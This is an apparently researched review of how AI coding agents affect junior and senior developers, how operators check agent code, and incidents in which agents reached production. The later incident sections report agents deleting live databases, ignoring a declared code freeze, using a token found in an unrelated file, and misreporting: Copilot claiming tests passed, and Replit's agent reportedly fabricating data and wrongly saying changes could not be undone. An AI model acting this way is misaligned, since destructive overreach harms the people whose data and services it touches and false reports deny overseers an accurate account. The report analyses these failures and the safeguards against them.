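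Most of these problems bias the raw figures downward, so the true speedup is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that newer models speed developers up materially. By May, METR had turned to a survey, while warning that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

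The estimated gain was smaller for the new recruits than for the returning developers. If familiarity with the code were the main limit on the gain, the recruits should have gained more, because METR chose them partly from smaller and less mature projects. But with such wide ranges and so much self-selection, this is only a weak reason to doubt that explanation.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

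The largest study of agents by career stage is Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). It followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, as Claude Code and Copilot CLI (GitHub's agent for the terminal) spread. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the study estimated they would have otherwise, and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. Most engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so this is the gain from adding a command-line agent.

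Juniors were less likely to try the new tools, the reverse of what happened with autocomplete. Compared with mid-level engineers, those at the two most junior levels had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI, and those at the second most senior level had about 22% higher odds. One engineer in an internal survey doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use agents as effectively as senior engineers.

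Juniors who did use the agents nevertheless gained more than mid-level engineers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks in which an engineer used an agent with weeks in which the same engineer did not. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests. The increase was larger for engineers below mid-level and for senior managers. It was also larger for the newest and longest-serving staff than for those in between.

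The percentage gain falls with experience and then rises again, so it doesn't fit a simple account in which AI tools either widen or narrow the gap. Among engineers who don't manage people, the percentages suggest that the gap narrows, although the absolute gap could still have grown if senior engineers already merged many more pull requests. The most senior group, where the gain rises again, includes managers, many of whom may have had little time to code before they could hand a task to an agent between meetings.

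The estimate for people in their first year is very large, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it with caution. They excluded anyone who first used an agent less than six months after joining Microsoft, because new staff merge more code as they settle in, whatever tools they use. Some of the remaining first-year staff were probably still settling in.

The comparison between weeks has another weakness. If engineers use agents heavily in weeks of small, routine jobs and put them aside for harder work, the easier work would explain some of the extra pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat this result as an association. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

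### Why the results disagree

| Study | Tools and period | Measure of experience | Measure of output | Result by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–2023 | Job level, time at Microsoft | Pull requests | Juniors gained more, but not significantly |
| Daniotti and colleagues | All AI-written code, 2019–2024 | Years on GitHub | Commits | Only seniors clearly gained |
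| Becker and colleagues | Cursor, early 2025 | Experienced developers only | Time per task | 19% slower, no juniors |
| METR | Agents and other tools, from August 2025 | Experienced developers only | Time per task | 4% to 18% faster, unreliable, no juniors |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Career stage, time at Microsoft | Merged pull requests | Junior engineers and senior managers gained most |

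The shift from autocomplete to agents doesn't explain whether junior or senior developers gain more from AI tools. The GitHub data, which ends in 2024, before agents were common, shows seniors gaining more. With the agents of 2026, junior engineers at Microsoft gained more than mid-level ones, and Demirer and colleagues likewise found larger effects for less active developers. METR's two trials suggest that the tool's generation does matter a great deal for the size of the gain.

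The choice of output measure explains more of the conflict. Daniotti and colleagues counted commits, and on that measure Microsoft's juniors and seniors made similar gains. Most of the apparent contradiction between the two studies therefore comes from the pull-request figures, which are uncertain. The same tool can apparently favour either group, depending on what researchers measure. In *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, Ye (2025) found that the launch of Copilot raised senior developers' coding productivity on companies' open-source projects, while juniors created more valuable projects.

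None of these measures shows what happened to the code once it was live. Suppose that one in ten of the junior's changes in the invented pair, and one in twenty of the senior's, contains a serious fault. AI raises the pair's combined output by 30%, from 30 tasks a month to 39. Their serious faults rise by about 33%, from 2.0 a month to 2.65, even if neither developer becomes more careless. A company could see this as juniors catching up while its production systems received more faulty changes, with a growing share of them from juniors.

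The studies also measure experience differently. A senior engineer who has just joined Microsoft counts as short-tenure in the Microsoft data, and as a newcomer in the GitHub data if her previous employers kept their code private. AI may help people who don't know a codebase by explaining it to them, and may also help people who can judge code, because they waste less time on bad output. If both effects are real, they would produce larger gains for new staff at Microsoft, larger gains for seniors on GitHub, and a slowdown for METR's maintainers, who knew their projects too well to need the explanations. This is a guess, and testing it would require a study that measured both codebase familiarity and general coding experience in the same people.

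Differences in task difficulty could lead AI tools to narrow the gap between juniors and seniors even if skill made no difference. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that AI tends to help less as tasks become more complex. Companies tend to give seniors the harder work, so seniors may gain less. The review reports that juniors appear to benefit more, though there is no clear consensus, and that results for seniors range from benefits only for seniors to declines.

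Self-selection affects each study differently. The Copilot trials estimate the effect on people who adopted Copilot because they were offered it, and at Accenture some may have signed up mainly to satisfy their managers. Microsoft's figures for agents cover only engineers who chose to use them and had merged at least two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout. Juniors who met both conditions were probably more capable than the average junior, so their large gains may not extend to juniors who have to use an agent because their team does.

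Early-career developers on GitHub had AI write more than a third of their code but did not measurably produce more, and it remains unclear why. They may have spent the time they saved correcting mistakes or learning, or they may have finished earlier. Many may also have been students with a fixed amount of coursework. A trial that randomly assigned juniors and seniors to work with or without current agents could settle much of this. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, but it already struggles to find experienced developers who will work without AI on half their tasks, and this design would require people willing to give it up altogether.

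## How operators check an agent's code, and what goes unnoticed

A merged pull request counts as output even if it contains a fault, so the safety of an agent's work depends heavily on how well its operator checks it. Experienced developers read more of an agent's code when they know the system, but they also miss faults, and there is little direct evidence that juniors miss more.

### What a check involves

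An operator needs a statement of what the software should do before she reads the agent's code. For the payments change, the statement could be that each order is charged exactly once. Without it, she can learn from the code only what it does, and almost any behaviour can look deliberate.

She then reads the change, usually as a diff, which shows the lines the agent added and removed. A diff is good for finding mistakes in those lines, but much worse for finding a missing line or another program that relied on the old behaviour.

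A test is useful only if it fails when the code is wrong. When an agent writes both the code and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. The shop's stand-in for the payment processor never lost a reply, so even a bad retry loop would have passed the tests. An operator can check for this problem by breaking the code on purpose. If she removes the reference number and the tests still pass, they don't protect against double charges.

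The code doesn't show some of the facts an operator needs, such as how many rows a live table holds, which other programs use it and when customers are busiest. An agent with access to the production system could look up some of them, but a careful company may not allow that access.

### A database change that passes its tests

Suppose the operator now knows that payments need reference numbers and tells the agent to add one to every payment in the database, including old ones. The shop uses PostgreSQL, a common database system. The agent writes a single-command migration that adds a column and fills it with a different random identifier for each row. On the test database, which holds 200 payments, the migration finishes at once and all the tests pass.

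The live table holds 300 million payments. Current versions of PostgreSQL can add a column almost instantly if every existing row gets the same value, because the system stores that value once. Different values force it to rewrite the whole table, and nobody else can read or write the table until it finishes. If PostgreSQL rewrites $r$ rows a second, a table of $n$ rows stays locked for

$$t = \frac{n}{r}$$

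At 100,000 rows a second, that takes 0.002 seconds on the test table and 3,000 seconds on the live one, so the shop can't take payments for 50 minutes.

A fluent programmer could read this migration and find nothing wrong, because it does what the operator asked. The bookkeeper who recognises duplicate charges wouldn't see the problem either. To see it, the operator has to know how PostgreSQL fills a new column and that this table is large and busy. The developer who has spent eight months on the payments service probably knows the table's size and traffic but may not know how PostgreSQL fills the column. If she thinks to ask the agent how long the command would take on 300 million rows, though, a current model would probably warn her about the lock.

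A safer migration adds an empty column, which takes an instant, and then fills in the old rows a few thousand at a time. But adding the column still briefly needs the same lock, so the command has to wait for any query already using the table, and new queries queue up behind it. If the nightly program that retries failed charges keeps the table in use for twenty minutes, customers could wait that long too. Only someone who knows about that program would think to run the migration at another time.

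### How experienced professionals supervise agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* is the closest look at how professionals check agents' work. Between August and October 2025, the study observed 13 developers working with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All of them had at least three years of professional experience, so the study includes no junior operators for comparison.

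Nine of the 13 developers were working within their own expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation, without necessarily reading its code. They still watched what the program did, two of them refused software packages the agent tried to install, and one used a debugger to trace the agent's faulty code. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing program.

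So experienced people may stop reading code when they don't know the area well, which is when a plausible mistake is hardest to spot by other means. But the groups are tiny, and all five developers working on production software were among the nine who read everything. They may have read more because the stakes were higher, and we can't tell from the study whether the stakes or their familiarity with the area made the difference.

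The developers also kept each task small enough to check, typically giving the agent about two steps per prompt. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Five of the 13 tested more systematically when they used agents, and one of those five had the agent write tests for every change. The developers still tested databases, user interfaces and remote applications by hand. An operator who tests a migration by hand on a small database would still miss the lock.

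In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. Seventeen considered agents unsuitable for fitting new code into existing or legacy systems, and only three considered them suitable. For deployment infrastructure, eight considered them unsuitable and three suitable. These are opinions about the agents of 2025, and today's agents may well do better. The respondents were recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most developers, which makes their caution more notable.

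### Core and peripheral contributors

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined what developers did with 9,427 pull requests from Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Cursor in 1,391 open-source projects, up to August 2025. They scored each developer by the share of a project's pull requests that she had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral".

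| Measure | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 390 | 1,311 |
| Agent pull requests accepted | 1,060 | 5,759 |
| Of those, merged into the main branch | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Of those, edited by the developer first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged after all automated checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged with no automated checks run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core and peripheral developers also delegated different work. Documentation and testing made up 42.7% of core developers' accepted agent pull requests. Peripheral developers spread theirs almost evenly across documentation, tests, bug fixes and new features, so they relied on agents more than core developers did to change what the software does.

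The clearest gap in checking is in the last row, where peripheral developers were nearly twice as likely to merge an agent's work without running any automated checks, such as the project's tests. The figures for checks cover only cases in which the same developer assigned the task and merged the result, about 93% of accepted pull requests.

One of their examples shows why automated checks matter. A peripheral contributor asked Copilot to migrate user-interface tests, and the project's checks failed. Copilot then reported that it had fixed the problem and that all tests were passing, but the checks failed again. After further attempts, the developer accepted the pull request with two checks still failing. An operator who relied on Copilot's report would have believed the work was finished after the second attempt.

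Differences between the two groups of developers may explain less of the gap than they seem to. The groups may work in different projects, some of which have no automated checks. Peripheral developers also merged more of their changes into side branches, where checks often don't run and a fault does less harm. A few peripheral developers produced a disproportionate share of the agent pull requests, so their habits could account for much of the gap.

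Core developers commented somewhat more when they reviewed agents' code. But only 22% of accepted pull requests had any review comments, although some developers may have read the code without commenting. Cynthia and colleagues classified 340 sampled comments and found none from peripheral developers about timing or about the handling of resources, a category that includes databases. A reviewer might raise a fault like the migration's lock in such a comment. However, the overall difference between what core and peripheral developers commented on was not statistically significant.

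The study classes developers as core or peripheral by their involvement in one project, which is closer to familiarity with a codebase than to seniority. A student who maintains a small project is therefore classed as core, and a developer with twenty years' experience who contributes to a project twice a year as peripheral.

### Whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain

A fault can also go unnoticed because it does no harm until someone else has to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for another person to change. 151 people finished a task, and 95% of them were professional developers. Co-author Dave Farley helped recruit participants through his YouTube channel.

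In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new developers one of these solutions, written by someone unknown to them, to extend without AI. If AI-assisted code were much harder to understand, the developers extending it should have taken longer or left it in a worse state.

Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others, but times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. Code quality was similar, at 8.49 out of ten for the first group and 8.44 for the second. The tests ran about 70% of the code in both groups.

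This rules out a large effect but not a small one. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75. With that many, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth.

In the experiment, code started by an advanced Java developer scored 0.16 points higher for quality after the second phase than code started by a beginner. Having a habitual AI user start the code with AI raised quality by 0.10 points. Borg and colleagues conclude that Java proficiency mattered more than AI use, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. However, test coverage in the first phase was about ten percentage points lower for more skilled developers.

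The experiment is less informative about faults that reach production, because participants inherited only code that had passed the researchers' acceptance tests. Few participants were juniors, and the AI tools dated from late 2024, mostly before agents. The study did not cover security.

In the first phase, the typical AI user added no more code than participants working without AI, but four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, and one of them added 10,788. Nobody working without AI added more than 660. An operator who accepts 10,000 lines for one feature has probably not read them closely, even if the code is tidy.

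### Warnings and complexity after adopting Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), He, Miller and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a less reassuring pattern over several months. They identified 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, from the configuration files it leaves in a project, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files.

They used the months before adoption, and the projects that never adopted Cursor, to predict what would have happened to each adopter without it. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted outcomes:

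$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,t} \left( Y_{it} - \hat{Y}_{it}(0) \right)$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the logarithm of an outcome for project $i$ in month $t$ after adoption, $\hat{Y}_{it}(0)$ is its predicted value without Cursor, and $N$ is the number of monthly observations after adoption. The effect on warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely problems without running it, was 0.264, an increase of about 30% ($e^{0.264} - 1 \approx 0.30$).

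Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by about 42%. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months, while the increases in complexity and warnings lasted. The model adjusts for the size of the codebase, so growth alone should not explain these increases. More complex code takes longer to check, and the researchers also found that rising complexity and warnings slowed later work.

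A static-analysis warning may be a false alarm, and none of these figures counts actual failures. Half the projects had three or fewer contributors, so many probably had nobody available to review the code carefully. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its models were weaker than today's. The study by He and colleagues did not measure the developers' experience, so it can't show whether juniors produced more of the warnings.

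The two studies can both be right. Borg and colleagues had volunteers, mostly professionals, make one change to a small program and followed it through one handover. The study by He and colleagues followed whole projects as changes accumulated. Each change might add too little complexity for an experiment with 75 people to detect, but the complexity could still add up over hundreds of changes.

### Faults that experienced people miss

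Careful reading doesn't reliably protect an operator from subtle bugs. In a survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That includes at least 28 of the 29 careful readers, although they may have become careful only afterwards.

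Reading code can be a weak check. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. For example, an assertion might require that an account balance never falls below zero. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

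Suppose that 20% of an agent's assertions are wrong and the operator keeps the ones she judges correct. At these accuracy rates, the share of wrong assertions among those she keeps is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.51}{0.2 \times 0.51 + 0.8 \times 0.74} \approx 0.15$$

Her reading has reduced the share of wrong assertions from 20% to about 15%, but she has also thrown away a quarter of the good ones. An operator reading a familiar program might do much better, though she couldn't reliably tell from her own confidence whether she had.

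How code looks can also affect automation bias. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming puzzle, some with explanatory comments and some without. They measured how closely each person's final answer matched the AI's, but not whether people adopted faulty code. The comments affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, and the study found no sign that expertise protected them from this influence.

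An agent's explanations could make the problem worse, since they are usually fluent and confident. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites evidence that explanations, even wrong ones, increase people's reliance on AI recommendations. It also cites evidence that both novices and experts struggle to detect errors in AI-written code.

Having a second AI model review the code may not fix this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-written code reviews helped expert developers find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. Someone checking the migration might likewise spend her time on the column's name because the AI had commented on it, and never think about the lock.

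Developers later discard some of the AI code they first accept. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers ultimately kept only 52% of AI suggestions. This helps if they discard the faulty code before it goes live, but discarding a migration after it has locked the payments table doesn't undo the damage.

### Whether juniors miss more

The claim that juniors miss more faults is mostly an inference. The best test would give junior and senior operators the same faulty change from an agent and compare how many in each group find the fault, but none of the results above comes from such a test. Borg and colleagues measured Java skill but gave participants only working code, Li and colleagues measured expertise but not fault-finding, and Cynthia and colleagues measured involvement in a project.

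That inference is reasonable for faults like the lock, because an operator can't look for a danger she has never heard of. Beginners also struggle to understand AI-written code, according to *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025). But more experienced Cursor users accepted slightly more of the agent's edits, perhaps partly because they were overconfident.

There is even less evidence on how the security of code differs by developers' experience. In an early experiment, published by Perry and colleagues in 2023 and cited by Borg and colleagues, developers with AI assistants tended to write less secure code. Results from such experiments are mixed, according to He and colleagues, and now mainly of historical interest because the tools predate today's agents. The more recent finding that vibe-coded changes introduce more vulnerabilities comes from comparing ways of working, not levels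 of seniority.

A company can guard against some of these faults without relying on anyone to notice them. Rehearsing the migration on a full-size copy of the database would expose the 50-minute run time to a junior as well as a senior. PostgreSQL can also cancel any command that runs for more than, say, five seconds, which would leave the payments table unchanged. Someone who understands locks has to set that limit first, but it then protects the shop even when later operators don't understand them.

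## How a mistaken change reaches production: the incident record

A mistaken change damages a live system only if several things go wrong together. The agent forms a wrong plan, its credentials let it carry the plan out, and no independent check stops it. The harm then depends on the blast radius and on how quickly someone can restore the system. The expected damage from one task is

$$D = p \cdot a \cdot m \cdot L$$

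where $p$ is the chance that the agent's plan would damage the live system, $a$ is the chance that its credentials allow such a plan, $m$ is the chance that every check then misses it, and $L$ is the average loss when all three happen.

Suppose the online shop's agent forms a dangerous plan in one task out of 100, its credentials allow half of those plans, the operator misses a fifth of the allowed plans, and each resulting outage loses the shop 5,000 orders. The expected loss is five orders per task. With an operator who misses twice as many dangerous plans, it rises to ten. If the shop also restricts the credentials so that they allow only one dangerous plan in 50, the expected loss with the weaker operator falls to 0.4 orders per task.

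An operator's inexperience therefore matters much less where the agent's access is narrow. In a small company, though, the operator who approves the agent's commands has often also chosen its permissions and set up the backups.

No published incident shows that an operator's inexperience caused an outage. The operators whose backgrounds are public were all founders, and one of them teaches others to use the tool that deleted his database.

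### Amazon's December 2025 interruption

The most disputed incident occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a tool customers use to calculate their costs was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

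In *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore relays more details from the newspaper's original February 2026 report, which relied on unnamed employees. They said AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, contrary to normal practice. One senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

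Amazon blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts differ more on the cause than on the events. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but argues that this could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed it either way, but an engineer working by hand might never have chosen to delete a live environment. The outage required a bad plan, permissions that allowed it and the lack of a second reviewer, so Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI error", covers only part of the cause.

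Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers agents' access. It's also unclear whether the peer reviews each change or only the decision to grant access. Reviewing each change would catch more bad plans than reviewing access, which would instead limit what a bad plan could do.

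The Financial Times and Amazon also dispute a second incident. The newspaper reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages, and Amazon called the claim about a second AWS event entirely false. An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company's denial was about where the incident occurred.

Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, which gives it a commercial reason to blame the access settings. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter, notes that the company does not normally demand corrections to coverage of routine outages. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some employees were unhappy about Amazon's push to use AI. Neither side has said how experienced the engineer was. The engineer's broad permissions are poor evidence of seniority, because Amazon says they were broader than expected.

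### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week in early March 2026. NDTV describes two of them from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents listed Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, as a contributing factor. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

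Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, then asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting. According to the Financial Times, his briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported, citing the note, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

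Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In its own statement, Amazon also denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved such tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

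Amazon adds that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions, but doesn't say which ones. The newspaper may have withdrawn its claim about the sign-off rule or changed something else, such as its account of AI's part in the outages.

CNBC also obtained internal documents. In them, according to Roytburg, Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI, and planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV reports that under this plan, for 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems would have to get two reviewers, document the change in an approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks.

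Someone removed the reference to generative AI from the briefing document before the meeting. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) and Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) credit CNBC with discovering this, while Roytburg credits the Financial Times. Amazon may have wanted to hide AI's role, or someone may have checked the incidents and found that the first draft was wrong.

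The reported approval requirements depend on how critical the system is, not on the engineer's rank or whether AI helped. Amazon could therefore have made approvals much stricter and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial. Treadwell may have proposed the sign-off rule without Amazon adopting it, or the newspaper may have misread the note. Even if the rule were confirmed, it would be evidence only that a manager considered juniors riskier, not that a junior had caused an outage.

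The wiki incident was probably the 2 March outage, since that is the one the documents connect with Q. An operator who knew that the wiki was out of date could have rejected the advice, but that takes familiarity with the company's own systems, which doesn't necessarily come with seniority. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have, which would have been a problem whoever made the mistake.

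If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the 5 March outage resulted from a skipped approval without an AI agent, and it lost more than 50 times as many orders as the incident that did involve AI.

### An expert who deleted his own database

The most detailed account of a deletion comes from an expert, Alexey Grigorev. He founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses, and he teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a "state file". In February 2026, an agent used Terraform to delete DataTalks.Club's live course platform, including 2.5 years of students' homework and projects.

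Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he wanted a new website to share the platform's infrastructure to save five to ten dollars a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it. He had also just changed laptops and left Terraform's state file, its record of the existing infrastructure, on the old one. Without that file, Terraform began to build everything again.

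Grigorev had switched off the agent's permission requests. In an interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls seeing a plan for about 100 new resources when he had expected five or six. The agent began creating them before he had taken in the number. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone, and show him the list first.

During the cleanup, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's record now described the live platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the record, as simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought the proposal sensible and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

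A little earlier, the same command would have been safe because the record listed only the duplicates. Grigorev knew what `terraform destroy` does, but he couldn't apply that knowledge because he had delegated the work and didn't know the agent had replaced that record with the live one. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live record there and then run the command.

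Grigorev's expertise may have made things worse. He describes his remaining problem as overconfidence in his Terraform skills, and a beginner might have accepted the agent's original advice to keep the projects apart. Many experts would have checked the record before destroying anything, but this one case shows that a senior operator can fail at every step, since Grigorev chose the permissions, approved the command and designed the backups himself.

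### Instructions that nothing enforced

Grigorev's order not to touch production existed only in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the platform. The same weakness appears in the best-known incident of 2025, in which an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses.

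Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin was trying out vibe coding and had declared a "code and action freeze". The agent made changes anyway and erased records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. Lemkin said it also fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

The platform does not seem to have enforced the freeze. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. Analytics India Magazine reports that Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically, and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and talk. Either measure would protect operators even if their instructions were unclear or the agent ignored them.

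Warnings built into a tool can fail in the same way. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) describes an agent that received a request about one field and ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's settings pointed at the live database, and the tool's error message included the option for overriding the warning. Madden leads engineering at Prisma, which makes database software, and his article promotes a new version without such overrides. His point about agents still seems right, because an agent trying to finish a task will tend to treat an error message as advice.

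### Test environments with a route to production

Separating test systems from live ones protects the live ones only if the agent cannot reach them. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses, had a staging environment, a copy of its system for testing changes. In April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task there.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token (a password that programs use) and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record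 of them.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete databases. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to pick, and the easiest route gave more access than the work required. By either account, the staging environment had been connected to production since someone saved the token in that file.

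When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation after the event is new text that may not describe what led to the command. The history of the token is much better evidence of what went wrong.

In July 2026, an agent gave a tool the address of a live database instead of a disposable one. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project and allowed it to run commands by itself. Within about ten minutes, the agent had emptied the database's 22 tables, including those that held users and reviews.

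The agent had run Prisma's command for comparing two versions of a database. The command rebuilds the database's history in a scratch copy, called a shadow database, which it wipes at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Madden notes that Prisma's documentation warns against this, and that the mistake is possible because some hosting services require users to set up the shadow database by hand.

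The command that caused this deletion, `prisma migrate diff`, looks like a harmless comparison, and only an operator who knew about shadow databases would have seen the danger. But this developer let the agent run commands without asking first, so even an expert would probably not have noticed the command in time. A read-only connection, or a connection to a copy of the database, would have protected the data regardless of the operator's expertise.

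### Backups that disappeared with the data

A backup limits the damage only if the same mistake can't delete it too. Grigorev expected to restore the copy that AWS had made at 2 a.m. that day, but AWS had deleted his automated backups along with the database. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted, and the most recent copy Crane had at first was three months old.

Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data because the hosting company had kept copies they didn't know about. Grigorev paid for higher-level support, and AWS restored a hidden snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. Railway had off-site disaster backups. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane said that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. However, Crane's first account, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, describes alerting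 the chief executive within ten minutes. Most of the delay was therefore probably in reaching someone who could help, not in restoring the data.

Lemkin's agent told him that he could not undo its changes, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, and Masad said that users could restore a project from backups with one click. An operator who knew the product better might have tried a rollback at once. Inexperience with the tool may have slowed the recovery, though it did not cause the deletion.

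The repairs that followed mostly reduce the harm from any operator's mistake. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company now applies the same delay to deletion commands sent by programs. Grigorev now exports backups to separate storage and has a program restore one every night to check that it works. He also runs every destructive command himself. He still keeps development and production in one AWS account because he considers full separation excessive for a one-person project.

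### Whether juniority caused any of these incidents

| Incident | Operator | What is public about the operator's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Jason Lemkin | Investor and chief executive; coding experience unclear |
| AWS, December 2025 | Unnamed engineer | Nothing about seniority |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Alexey Grigorev | Former Java developer, over ten years in machine learning, teaches Terraform |
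| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Unnamed engineer | Nothing about seniority |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Probably Jer Crane | Founder; years of programming not stated |
| Personal project, July 2026 | Unnamed developer | Not stated |

None of these cases identifies a junior operator or shows that inexperience caused the incident. Lemkin comes closest to a novice, but his background is uncertain because Fortune's article first calls his project a software engineer's experiment and then describes him as a tech entrepreneur. A senior engineer who declared the same freeze would also have relied on an unenforced instruction.

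The lack of reported incidents involving juniors is weak evidence that juniors are safe. Founders have access to everything and are free to publish their mistakes. When a junior employee deletes something, the employer decides whether to disclose it, and most have little reason to. AWS, for example, publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of incidents that involve founders.

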